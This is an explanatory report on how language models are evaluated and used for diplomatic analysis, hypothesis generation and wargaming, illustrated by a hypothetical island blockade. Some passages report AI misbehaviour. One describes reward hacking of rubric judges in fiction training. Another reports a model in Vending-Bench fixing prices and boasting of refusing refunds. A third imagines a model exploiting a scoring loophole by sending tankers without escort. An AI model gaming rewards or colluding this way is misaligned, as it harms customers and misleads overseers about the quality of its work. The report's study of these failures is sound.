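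The two numbers would match if the forecaster saw everything that influenced the ministry's choice, but much of that material is secret, and some of it is a minister's hunch that nobody wrote down. A government could also learn the true effects over time by choosing between convoys and sanctions at random, but no government will decide whether to deploy warships that way.

Forecasts are more reliable on questions whose answers hardly depend on the ministry's choice, such as whether a storm will close the northern channel next week or whether Kasmar's central bank will run short of dollars by spring. Good probabilities on these questions improve any plan, and the ministry can check the forecaster's record on them, but it still has to do the rest of the reasoning itself.

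### Rubrics and judge models

Graders can score a memo before the outcome is known. A rubric for advice on Lorrin might cover whether the memo states its assumptions, gives each option an end date, cites its evidence and considers how Kasmar could respond. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores or compares outputs, can apply the rubric to thousands of memos overnight. Developers can then use its scores as a training reward.

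The hope is that judging is easier than producing. Plenty of people can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the generation-verification gap and tests for it in short stories. A small model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and picked its favourite. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then judged the pick against a single attempt. The favourites won more than half the time, and more often when the small model had more stories to choose from, so it could recognise better work than it usually wrote.

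But training on a judge's marks can easily go wrong. With a fixed rubric, the marks rose steadily almost to the maximum during training, but the stories were not consistently better than the untrained model's. This is the reward hacking that DeepSeek worried about. In a second test, Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion each, such as the coherence of the plot. The models kept improving on their criterion throughout training, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

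Their remedy changes both the judge and the rubric. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, now compares each story with the others written for the same prompt instead of giving it marks out of ten. A story that beats five of seven rivals scores about 0.71. Training also adds a new criterion to the rubric every 100 steps, so that the rubric changes before the model has learned to exploit it. The new criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's work 70.5 per cent of the time.

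The result is solid for fiction, partly because people confirmed it. The machine judges agreed less well with one another. On a separate writing test, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 69.3 per cent of comparisons, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 59.2 per cent. The trained model also scored higher on the rubric when GPT-5.2 did the marking (50.1, up from 45.4), but slightly lower when Claude did (40.0, down from 40.8). If the choice of judge matters this much for stories, a ministry would need to know a lot about the judge used to train its AI adviser.

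Motwani and colleagues also tried the method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria. They report a 14.6 per cent improvement over the untrained model, compared with 8.3 per cent with a fixed rubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* doesn't test any foreign policy task, and the health gains aren't evidence that the method works for strategy. Many of the health criteria cover things a judge can more or less look up, such as whether a reply lists all the side effects of a treatment, and several medical professionals had agreed on the criteria for part of the test.

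There is also reason to doubt that the gap between judging and producing is as wide in strategy as in fiction. A reader has the whole of a short story in front of her, but a convoy memo doesn't include Kasmar's actual reaction, which determines whether the advice was good. She can still compare two memos for clarity, coverage and logic, and a judge model may do this quite well. But if "considers how Kasmar could respond" earns marks, training will produce memos with a paragraph on Kasmar's response, and the judge can't independently check whether Kasmar would respond that way.

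Rubric scoring raises similar doubts even when outcomes become known. According to Han and colleagues, the company UniPat AI trained forecasting models on rubric scores for how they made their forecasts, not on whether the forecasts came true. They object that this leaves a gap between what training rewards and the purpose of a forecaster. A rubric is still a good way to catch a memo that recommends waiting without specifying when to stop.

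### Games with a winner

Games supply the missing outcome. Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, seems especially suitable because it depends on negotiation. Seven players make private deals, which they are free to break, then write down their orders and reveal them all at once. A player wins outright by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map.

In 2022 Meta's researchers described Cicero, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy, in the journal *Science*. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Cicero combined a language model, which read and wrote the messages, with a planning program that predicted the other players' orders and chose its own. The planner learned partly by playing against itself. Although the game has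 a clear winner and the planner could play as many practice games as the team wanted, the team did not rely on winning alone. They also kept its play close to the way people play, because a program that learns only from beating its own copies can develop habits that no human ally would understand.

Cicero's score had a limitation that newer tests share. The league counted supply centres, so Cicero lost no points for abandoning an ally on the last turn, whereas Lorrin's government would remember the betrayal. ChinaTalk describes a later experiment in which Good Start Labs had several language models play Diplomacy against one another. Claude often settled for peace when it could have tried to win. That is weak play in Diplomacy, but a foreign ministry might have wanted it.

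Bad conduct can also score well. In Vending-Bench, which scores models on running a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its rivals and boasted of refusing refunds. The benchmark rewards earnings, and price-fixing is profitable. A scored version of the Lorrin game would create the same kind of incentive. Suppose a player gains one point for each tanker that docks and loses ten for a war, but the rules check for war only when a warship enters the channel. A model that played thousands of rounds would learn to send tankers without an escort, because the rules would then never check for war. A human control group would overrule this tactic. A language model acting as referee might not, or might do so inconsistently.

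Some newer tests use much longer games. John Chen of the University of Arizona has language models lead civilisations in the computer game Civilization V for up to 500 turns, against rivals who can form and break alliances. In *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, a ChinaTalk podcast from the summer of 2026, the host Jordan Schneider compared the models' skill to that of a seven-year-old with 20 hours of practice. The programme's summary mentions terrible second-order reasoning (working out what the first effects of a move will lead to). Chen attributes much of the weakness to the game's complexity.

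This is a fair criticism of the models. A model that loses track of a long plan in a world with fixed rules gives no reason to trust its long plans for a world without them. But a model that mastered Civilization would have shown only that it had learned to win in a world where the game's designers decided how quickly cities recover from a nuclear attack and what counts as victory. A game's points and victory conditions are its designers' answer to the question that divided the two officials in the ministry, and a player has to accept that answer to win.

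Designers can also measure a model's preferences without naming a winner. The CFPD benchmark, as ChinaTalk describes it, gives models 400 multiple-choice scenarios and counts how often they choose each kind of option. Qwen2 72B was significantly more inclined to escalate than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ministry would want to know this before it consulted the model. But the count doesn't show in which scenarios escalation would have been a mistake.

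### Replaying declassified cases

Past crises had real stakes and known outcomes, and archives often show what the other side was thinking. To replay one, a designer picks a date and collects only the documents that officials had by then. The model reads the file, predicts what will happen and recommends a course of action. The designer then compares the predictions with what happened.

ChinaTalk suggests giving a model a seat in ExComm, the group that advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. It also suggests comparing a model's judgements with declassified National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US intelligence agencies, to see whether the model would have foreseen the split between China and the Soviet Union. It adds that this will be hard to do for events in the models' training data.

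Historical cases are hard to score because the model has been trained on accounts of how they ended. If it warns Kennedy that an invasion of Cuba might meet tactical nuclear weapons, it may have reasoned from the file it was given or drawn on a history book, and the warning would look the same either way. The Soviet Union and China did split, so a model that predicts the split gets full marks even if the evidence at the time was too weak to support the prediction.

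Using an altered version of history doesn't remove the problem. ChinaTalk mentions WarAgent, in which researchers at Rutgers and the University of Michigan used GPT-3.5 to simulate a 1914 where Austria-Hungary did not declare war over the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Some version of the First World War broke out in every run. The experiment can't show whether the alliances and rivalries of the time made war very likely whatever Austria-Hungary did, as some historians believe, or whether the model repeated the usual story because it had been trained on thousands of accounts of 1914 in which war comes next.

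Researchers who train forecasters try to prevent this kind of contamination. Ye and colleagues use only events that happened after the model they train was released. Chandak and colleagues avoid live search engines, because publishers update old articles and later events affect the ranking of results. They use fixed monthly snapshots of the news and exclude articles from the month before each question resolves. They also found that the developers of Qwen3, the model they trained, had not said when its training data ended, and that the model gave inconsistent dates when they asked it.

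None of these precautions helps much with declassified files. Governments usually take decades to open them, and by then historians have written about the case at length and models have trained on what they wrote. The outcome of a recent crisis may be missing from a new model's training data, but the documents are still secret. A designer could disguise an old case by changing names and places, but a strong model would probably still recognise a case like the Cuban missile crisis. If the designer altered the case enough to prevent that, the real outcome would no longer be the right answer.

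Replaying a past crisis is more useful for finding a model's faults than for showing its skill. If a model misinterprets a cable in the file, ignores a deadline or recommends invading Cuba despite being trained on accounts of how dangerous that would have been, contamination doesn't excuse the error. A good performance is harder to interpret because the model may be reproducing the history it was trained on. Even a model trained on nothing about 1962 would be scored against a single outcome, and Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how close the crisis came to ending differently.

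ChinaTalk held its contest to get better tests than these. It offered $25,000 in prizes, with a grant from Coefficient Giving, for ways to evaluate models for diplomatic and strategic users. Entries were due by 1 September 2026. The organisers wanted at least some actual test material, not just a concept, and said entrants needed no experience with AI. Chen was one of the judges. ChinaTalk has since announced the winners of a separate essay contest, but no winning entry from the evaluation contest seems to be public yet.

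## How do analysts use a model to find hypotheses and explore scenarios?

The ministry has to work out why Kasmar declared its inspection zone before it can compare a convoy with sanctions. The analyst on the Lorrin desk has shipping data, embassy cables and a few intelligence reports, but she can't find the reason in any of them. A model can help her at this stage, even though nobody can score its strategic advice, because she only needs explanations worth investigating.

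### From a file of facts to a list of explanations

The analyst starts by removing her office's opinion from the file. If the file says that Kasmar is bluffing, most of the model's explanations will probably be variations on a bluff. She writes that the coastguard turned back four tankers in six days, rather than that Kasmar is tightening its grip. Even the word "blockade" is a conclusion, since Kasmar says it is inspecting ships for safety.

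Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, took the same precaution in building a test of how well models form hypotheses. They took finished documents, such as US accident investigations, and removed the explanations. Their instructions for accident cases were to include times, instrument readings, maintenance records and warnings that nobody acted on, and not to use phrases such as "contributed to". A ministry could use much the same list.

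The analyst then asks the model for several explanations that differ in substance, and for the facts in the file that support each one. "Kasmar wants concessions" and "Kasmar wants a stronger bargaining position" are the same explanation in different words. Asking again on another day can bring out more ideas. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which military documents it could usefully summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list also included field exercises and after-action reviews. They call this inconsistency a major concern for military applications, but it suits an analyst who is collecting ideas.

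Next, for each pair of explanations, she asks what evidence the ministry should expect to see if one is true but not if the other is. The model might suggest checking whether Kasmar's landing ships are ready for sea, or how often state television mentions the zone. It might also suggest things that no embassy or satellite could observe, so she needs colleagues who know what the ministry can find out.

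She also asks what assumptions each explanation depends on. Zhong and colleagues describe an assumptions check, which sorts them into well supported, reasonable and fragile, and turns the fragile ones into new hypotheses. Everyone on the Lorrin desk has assumed that the coastguard is following orders from Kasmar's capital. If that assumption is fragile, another explanation is that a regional commander went too far and his government is too embarrassed to disown him. A threat would then be a poor response, because the government may mainly need a quiet way out. In a related exercise, the premortem, the analyst tells the model that the office's favourite explanation has turned out to be wrong and asks how the office came to believe it.

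Finally, people sort the results. They discard explanations that contradict known facts, merge duplicates and assign someone to investigate each of the rest. Johansson and Riihonen sorted Copilot's ideas. Copilot had suggested using language models to manage inventories and supply chains, for example, but they doubted that this would improve on existing software. They concluded that the most promising uses were summarising and generating text, a much narrower range than Copilot had listed.

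### Evidence that fits every explanation

Intelligence agencies have long used structured analytic techniques, set procedures for bringing out assumptions and alternative explanations. In one of them, analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst makes a table of explanations and evidence and marks whether each item of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. The explanation with the fewest inconsistencies ranks highest. This counters the habit of collecting evidence for a favoured explanation.

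Suppose the model and the office have settled on three explanations. Kasmar may be bluffing to win concessions, preparing to invade, or putting on a show for voters at home. They have four items of evidence:

| Evidence | Bluff | Preparation for invasion | Domestic politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The coastguard boards a tanker and detains its crew | C | C | C |
| Kasmar's state television barely mentions the zone | C | C | I |
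| Kasmar's landing ships are in dock for another three months | C | I | C |
| Kasmar secretly moves blood supplies to the coast | I | C | I |
| Inconsistencies | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A government putting on a show for voters would want it on television, so the lack of coverage counts against domestic politics as the motive. An invasion would require landing ships. The blood supplies count against a bluff because a government trying to frighten its neighbour would have no reason to hide such preparations.

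All three explanations predict the boarding equally well, so it can't help the analyst choose between them, even though it is the most dramatic event in the file and a memo would probably open with it. Bayes's theorem shows why. Suppose she gives a bluff a probability of 50 per cent, an invasion 20 and domestic politics 30, and thinks a boarding was 90 per cent likely under each. Multiplying all three probabilities by 0.9 and rescaling them to add up to 100 gives 50, 20 and 30 again. The silence on television does help if it was 60 per cent likely under a bluff or an invasion but only 10 per cent likely under domestic politics. The same calculation then cuts domestic politics from 30 per cent to about 7, and raises a bluff to 67 and an invasion to 27.

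The table leaves bluff and invasion tied, but it shows the analyst what to check. The only evidence against a bluff is the report about the blood supplies, and the only evidence against an invasion is the report that the landing ships are not ready to sail. Calling the people who collected those two reports would help more than another week of counting tankers.

The method has weaknesses, which can be easy to miss when a model fills in the table quickly and neatly. Each letter is a judgement. For example, a bluffer might let news of the "secret" blood shipment leak on purpose, which would turn that I into a C. The explanations can also overlap, since a government may bluff abroad to please voters at home, and the right explanation may not be in the table. The analyst would be wise to fill in her own letters before she sees the model's. Where the two sets differ, one usually rests on an assumption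 that the other does not.

### Scenarios from a few drivers

Analysts need scenarios to work out what Kasmar might do next. They often build them from a few drivers, the uncertainties that most affect how events turn out. In the version that Zhong and colleagues call morphological analysis, the analyst breaks the problem into three to five dimensions, lists the possible values of each, goes through all the combinations and removes the impossible ones.

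The Lorrin desk picks three drivers: whether Kasmar wants concessions or the island itself, whether fuel arrives before Lorrin's stocks run out, and whether other countries join the escort. Each driver has two possible values, which gives eight combinations. Five drivers with three values each would give 243. A model could write up all 243 in an afternoon, but that is more than anyone would read.

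The staff strike out the two combinations in which other countries join but no fuel arrives, because those countries would bring fuel from their own reserves. They write down this reason in case it turns out to be wrong. They also merge the two combinations in which Kasmar wants only concessions and the fuel arrives, because the ministry's policy would be the same whether or not other countries joined. This leaves five scenarios. The model drafts each as a dated sequence of events, with the earliest sign that it was under way and the decision the minister would then face. The staff correct anything a Kasmar specialist finds absurd.

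Working through combinations also guards against the drift towards the worst case that CSIS found in American game design, because Kasmar wants only concessions in half of these combinations. But the number of scenarios isn't evidence of how likely any of them is. To explore one bad outcome, the analyst can tell the model that Kasmar's flag is flying over Lorrin's port in six weeks and ask how it got there. Johansson and Riihonen see some value in using a model's unlikely scenarios for training, as long as people oversee the process, because real opponents don't always behave logically.

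### How good are the hypotheses?

HypoArena, a test by Zhong and colleagues, covers the step in which a model reads a file without a conclusion and proposes explanations. Its 988 cases come from biomedical science, machine learning, social science, financial analysis, IT failures and safety investigation, but not from foreign policy.

GPT-5.4 turned each source document into a factual file and a set of hypotheses with supporting evidence, and other checks screened for leaked conclusions. Experts reviewed 60 cases from three of the fields and passed 92 per cent. Fifteen models then read the files and proposed hypotheses, one per case in the three scientific fields and any number in the other three. The hypotheses drawn from the source document, called the reference, also competed anonymously.

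A judge model compared two entries at a time, once in each order so that neither gained from coming first. The criteria included how well the hypotheses fitted the facts and whether they differed from one another. A statistical model turned the results into chess-style ratings, starting from 1,500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 1,654, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 was third. The reference was fourth with 1,591, and the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, had 1,290.

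The test doesn't show that three models form better hypotheses than professional investigators, because GPT-5.4, one of the competitors, wrote the reference. For accident cases, its instructions were to avoid copying the investigators' probable cause and to work from a different angle. The reference's rank also depends on the scoring. It fell to seventh with a second judge model. In a larger comparison of 31 entries, it came eighth in head-to-head judging but first when the judge scored each entry out of five.

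The machine's ranking matched expert opinion well. Experts in three fields made 1,500 comparisons of their own, and the two overall rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, meaning that they put about 95 per cent of pairs of models in the same order. Agreement was much higher in financial analysis (0.97) than in biomedical science (0.53). The two judge models gave the same verdict on only about two-thirds of individual comparisons. A ministry could therefore use such a judge to choose between models but shouldn't rely on it to choose between two memos.

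Neither the experts nor the judge had to decide which hypotheses were true. The judge was also told to favour a few well-supported hypotheses over many loosely supported ones, and to treat any person or thing that the file didn't mention as speculation. That is sensible for accident reports, but an official who asks "What have we missed?" may want to hear about an actor the file doesn't mention.

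### Do structured techniques help the model?

Zhong and colleagues also let the models choose from 12 techniques they adapted from Randolph Pherson and Richards Heuer's handbook for intelligence analysts. These included competing hypotheses, the assumptions check and the premortem. Nine models gained and six lost, and the average change was close to zero. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60.

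The ratings for each field are more informative than that average:

| Field | Models that gained | Models that lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical science | 2 | 13 |
| Machine learning | 5 | 10 |
| Social science | 4 | 11 |
| Financial analysis | 11 | 4 |
| IT failures | 10 | 5 |
| Safety investigation | 12 | 3 |

The techniques mostly helped when models could propose several explanations from a factual record, and mostly hurt when they had to propose a single scientific idea. Some of the changes were tiny, and the fields differ in other ways, but the Lorrin desk's work looks much more like safety investigation than biomedical science. The big difference is that Kasmar, unlike a failed valve, might try to mislead the people investigating it.

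Zhong and colleagues found that models sometimes worked out several plausible explanations in their intermediate steps but left most of them out of the final answer. Analysts who use these techniques should therefore read the intermediate steps as well.

*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026) reports a similar loss with an earlier type of model, GPT-4. The researchers gave it ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and checked its answers against a key of 15 hypotheses. GPT-4 covered ten of the hypotheses, six of them fully, when it handled the whole task at once, but only three when it followed set steps. Untrained online workers in earlier research had found four.

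The workers did far better on facts. They extracted 17 relevant facts in full, while GPT-4 covered six, all only in part, in the single pass and nine when it worked in steps. It might report that one suspect had "financial ties" to another but omit the bank account that proved it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the single-pass answer concentrated on hypotheses and didn't list its facts. Li and colleagues call the study preliminary, and little can be concluded from a test of one old model on ten documents. Still, it seems sensible for a ministry to divide the work in one of the ways they suggest, with people assembling the facts and the model proposing ways to connect them.

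### Do models give everyone the same ideas?

A model's list of explanations can be new to an analyst even if every other foreign ministry gets the same list. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than an official expects, and the "second and third opinion" that the Pentagon offers its staff may be more similar to the first than it appears.

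Another 2025 study, by Jiang and colleagues, called this sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time reportedly gave just two groups of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 newer models for such a metaphor 50 times each. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers, but the models also used sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many other images. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

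Schaeffer and colleagues also found a problem with the measurements. The hivemind study treated two answers as nearly the same if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but so did 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Answers can score high because they share a topic and style. The original study's pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Wenger and Kenett's result helps here because the hivemind study had no human answers for comparison.

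Schaeffer and colleagues measure variety with the effective number of ideas, which accounts for how often each idea appears. If a hundred answers about Kasmar were split equally among four explanations, the effective number would be 4. If 85 were "bluff" and each of the other three explanations appeared five times, it would be only about 1.8. For the time metaphors, it was 6.2 overall but 1.9 among answers that offered a single metaphor. Most of the rarer ideas came from answers that listed several. This suggests an official should ask for ten explanations in one reply instead of asking for one explanation ten times.

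Giving a model a persona also helps. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models with creative personas produced ideas in an average of 23.0 categories, compared with 18.8 without a persona. Personas of ordinary people did better still, though their lead was smaller with newer models. An analyst might therefore get more varied ideas by giving the model the personas of a dockworker, an insurer and a schoolteacher in Lorrin than those of three famous strategists.

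But prompting has limits. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, while models from different companies stayed within much the same range of ideas. This fits earlier work that, according to the paper, found that a model can improve one person's ideas while making people's ideas less varied overall. That may be acceptable for a single analyst, but allied governments that all consult similar models could all overlook the same possibility.

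*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* also found that people's first ideas were much more varied than those of a model without a persona. This is a good reason for everyone on the Lorrin desk to write down their own explanations before anyone uses the model. These experiments measured ideas that people and models produced separately on everyday creative tasks, and the size of the effect in a ministry is unknown.

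### Courses of action in the Air Force's trials

Once the ministry has an explanation it believes, it needs plans that would work. The US Air Force has compared people and software on this task in trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies built planning tools for the trials, some of which may use AI other than language models. The Air Force claimed that in the first trial, in 2025, the tools made decisions seven times faster without adding mistakes.

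In the second trial, in July 2025, military staff and software each worked out which weapons and aircraft should attack a given target. The staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the software was only sixteen times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He may have measured something different, but no account explains the gap.

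The accounts of quality also differ. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force article by Henley, puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of 300 options would be faulty, and somebody would have to find them. Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised the valid share above 90 per cent.

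In the third trial, in September 2025, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. The best tool reached 97 per cent and worked up to 90 per cent faster, as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. One participant described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

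These numbers do not show that software plans twice as well as officers, and Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and one participant had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the software retained better than people did. The winning company had also reformatted all the data for its tool beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force could carry out.

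The test also suited software, because checking whether an aircraft has the fuel to reach a target, or whether a missile can destroy it, is similar to checking the arithmetic in the convoy plan, which a program can do. In the Lorrin crisis, the staff might use such a tool to find a route nobody had considered, but they would not learn from it whether Kasmar was bluffing.

The trials have since become more ambitious. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, which identified possible threats, matched forces to them and drafted courses of action. One captain said that his team completed five or six assignments in the time one used to take, but DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that the data analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial but gives no viability figures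 for it. Ohlund said in that article that the experiments were moving on to ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer".

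## How are models used inside wargames?

A wargame tests the Lorrin desk's convoy plan against people who react to it. A language model can help at almost every stage. It can draft the scenario, write injects, advise players, stand in for absent participants, turn typed orders into simulation commands, and sort the notes afterwards. The harm from its mistakes depends largely on whether anyone checks its output before it is used in the game.

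### Drafting scenarios and cards

Designers can check a model's output most easily before play begins, when they can still delete whatever they don't like. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, describes a prototype from the German armed forces' planning office that began at a NATO hackathon in 2024. One player defends the Baltic states against an aggressor for ten rounds. Each side can play three cards a round, such as a troop deployment or a diplomatic initiative, and the cards change scores for escalation, morale, communications and resources. If the escalation score reaches ten, both sides lose.

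The team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo existing cards as examples and asked for new ones that referred to recent real attacks. One new card, which took morale points from the victim, represented the 2015 hack of the German parliament, in which attackers stole confidential emails. The designers then reviewed the cards and adjusted their point values, because a single overpowered card can decide a game. Maps took many more attempts than cards. The team had also tried GPT-4, but chose the older model because it was more consistent and put fewer restrictions on military questions.

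The designers of the Lorrin game could ask for twenty injects in the same way and keep five. They would easily spot an absurd one. But each inject can look reasonable by itself, so they could miss a drift towards the worst case unless someone read all twenty together.

A model can also work from the game's own documents. The US Army's staff college had built such an assistant by the autumn of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It could process 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, about the length of a novel. Its documents included the full exercise scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and probability tables for missile engagements. Having these documents makes the model's answers about enemy missiles more likely to match the rest of the exercise, though it can still misread a table.

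Faster drafting may matter less than it seems. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), an article on a wargaming practitioner's site, argues that building the game was rarely what slowed designers down. Finding out what the sponsor wanted was harder, because the question raised in the first meeting usually wasn't the one that mattered. A minister in Lorrin might ask the designers whether a convoy would work, but really need to know whether the government could survive a sailor's death. A model could draft an excellent scenario about the convoy in ten minutes, but the players would still spend their day on the wrong question.

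### How Snow Globe runs a game

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, free software from the labs of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Snow Globe runs open-ended games entirely in text. A "control" program moderates the game. Each "player" program answers for one person and can have a persona, and a "team" program merges several players' answers. The software also keeps a "history" of everything that has happened in the game, in order.

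Suppose the Lorrin game ran on Snow Globe. The control adds the inject about the boarded tanker to the history. It then sends each player the history, that player's persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" On the ministry's side, an admiral and a finance minister each write a reply, and a designated leader combines the two into one move. Kasmar's player answers without seeing that move. The control then asks the model to combine both sides' plans into a narrative of the next month. It adds the narrative to the history, and the next turn begins.

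Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to this last request produced events that no player had ordered, such as unrest or a terrorist attack. The designer can also give each player a separate, incomplete history, so Kasmar's player wouldn't know what the ambassador had told Lorrin in private.

A person can take over any of these roles except the team program, which only passes messages along. A web page shows the human player the same text the model would have received and sends back the player's reply. One official could play against a simulated Kasmar, lead a team of simulated advisers or moderate a game between two models.

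Snow Globe randomises its answers so that a designer can run the same game many times and compare the results. Hogan and Brennen did this with a dispute over a province between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. They gave each leader either a "dove" persona, told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" persona, told to pursue the national goal even if it meant starting a war. They ran 20 games for each combination of personas, and each game had a single move that covered a year.

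| Azuristan's leader | Crimsonia's leader | Games with armed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one conflict and four could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. The jump from four to 14 is much harder to explain as luck. But the hawk personas explicitly permitted war, so the test mainly shows that the model's instructions affect the outcome of the game. It is weak evidence of how hawkish leaders behave, and Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw probabilities.

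### Six players and their advisers

In April 2025 the CIA and In-Q-Tel used Snow Globe to give six human players an AI adviser each while they worked together on a response to a crisis among fictional countries. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the exercise.

An earlier play-test went less well. The organisers used Mistral 7B, a small model that could run on their own computers and whose knowledge ended in 2022. Several players used it like a search engine for current events, and some became frustrated when it couldn't answer. The organisers also surveyed the players and wrote a personal assistant for each, but the assistants behaved much alike. In other tests, Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when its persona called for something else. With such a model, a player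 who picks an aggressive adviser to challenge the group's thinking may get a cautious one without realising it.

For the April game the organisers switched to the much larger GPT-4o and wrote a user guide with sample prompts. They also replaced the personal assistants with six ready-made personas:

- Pacifist, which prefers the least aggressive course of action
- Aggressor, which prefers the most aggressive one
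- Tactician, for immediate problems
- Strategist, for long-term outcomes
- Detail Oriented, for specific plans
- Big Picture, for overall goals

The players used all six, and this time the differences were noticeable. When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it gave a detailed list. When asked about Ukraine, the Tactician covered both the short and long term but kept returning to Ukraine's immediate role.

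In the survey afterwards, players gave the experience an average of 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters of respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered, and three-quarters said it had helped them or their team reach their goals. Half said it could handle ambiguous prompts, and the other half were neutral. All agreed that it "seemed accurate".

Brennan and colleagues don't say how many of the six players answered the survey. It was probably four, because five or six answers can't give an average of exactly 4.25 or a share of exactly three-quarters, so "three-quarters" probably means three people. Even if those four were a random sample of officials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of officials who would say the same would run from about 19 to 99 per cent.

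Some players met an option that was new to them, which shows that this can happen, but the survey is too small to show how often it would happen in other groups. It also can't show whether the new options were any good. There was no comparison group, so the players might have found as many new options by talking to a colleague for ten minutes. The answer about accuracy is weaker still, because players have few ways to check facts about a fictional country.

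The chat logs are better evidence because they record what players did, not just what they remembered. Players used their assistants to understand the scenario, look up facts, have concepts explained, compare courses of action, organise information and write up recommendations. They consulted the assistants often and were generally receptive to the advice. But only one of the six players, who had much more prompting experience than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. If officials treat AI advice the same way in their real work, a ministry should probably teach them to ask for sources before it gives them more personas.

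### When invention helps

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing statements that sound plausible but are false. Brennan and colleagues argue that this is a benefit in a wargame, and call the creativity a game needs "hallucination with purpose". Hogan and Brennan go further and say that a model that never hallucinated would create more problems than it solved.

If a player asks how Kasmar's fishermen feel about the inspection zone, the scenario probably contains no answer, so somebody has to invent one. Human control groups do this all the time. A model that only repeated the scenario's text couldn't run an open-ended game.

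The assistants in the April game mixed fiction with facts about the real world, and their fluent answers gave no sign of which was which. For example, an assistant might tell a Lorrin player that Kasmar's central bank has four months of reserves and that insurers can cancel war cover at seven days' notice. The control group can decide that the first statement is true in the game. But the second is a claim about the actual insurance market, and the player may put it in a real memo a month later without remembering where it came from.

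Invented details can also damage the game itself. If two teams' assistants invent different harbours for Lorrin, the teams will base their plans on different geography. Hogan and Brennen found that when Snow Globe's narratives went wrong, they often departed from the players' stated plans, usually by adding invented ones. A debrief based on such a narrative would examine decisions that nobody had made. A control group can limit the damage by treating only the facts in the shared history as part of the game, and by listing any claims about the real world for someone to check before the players go home.

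### Playing absent parties

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that works for the US military, built a system called SAGE that lets officials rehearse a crisis without convening a real national security council. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), SAGE simulates a meeting in which some or all of the policymakers are chatbots. It can also play a human player's staff, the agencies that carry out orders, foreign governments, enemy leaders or the referee.

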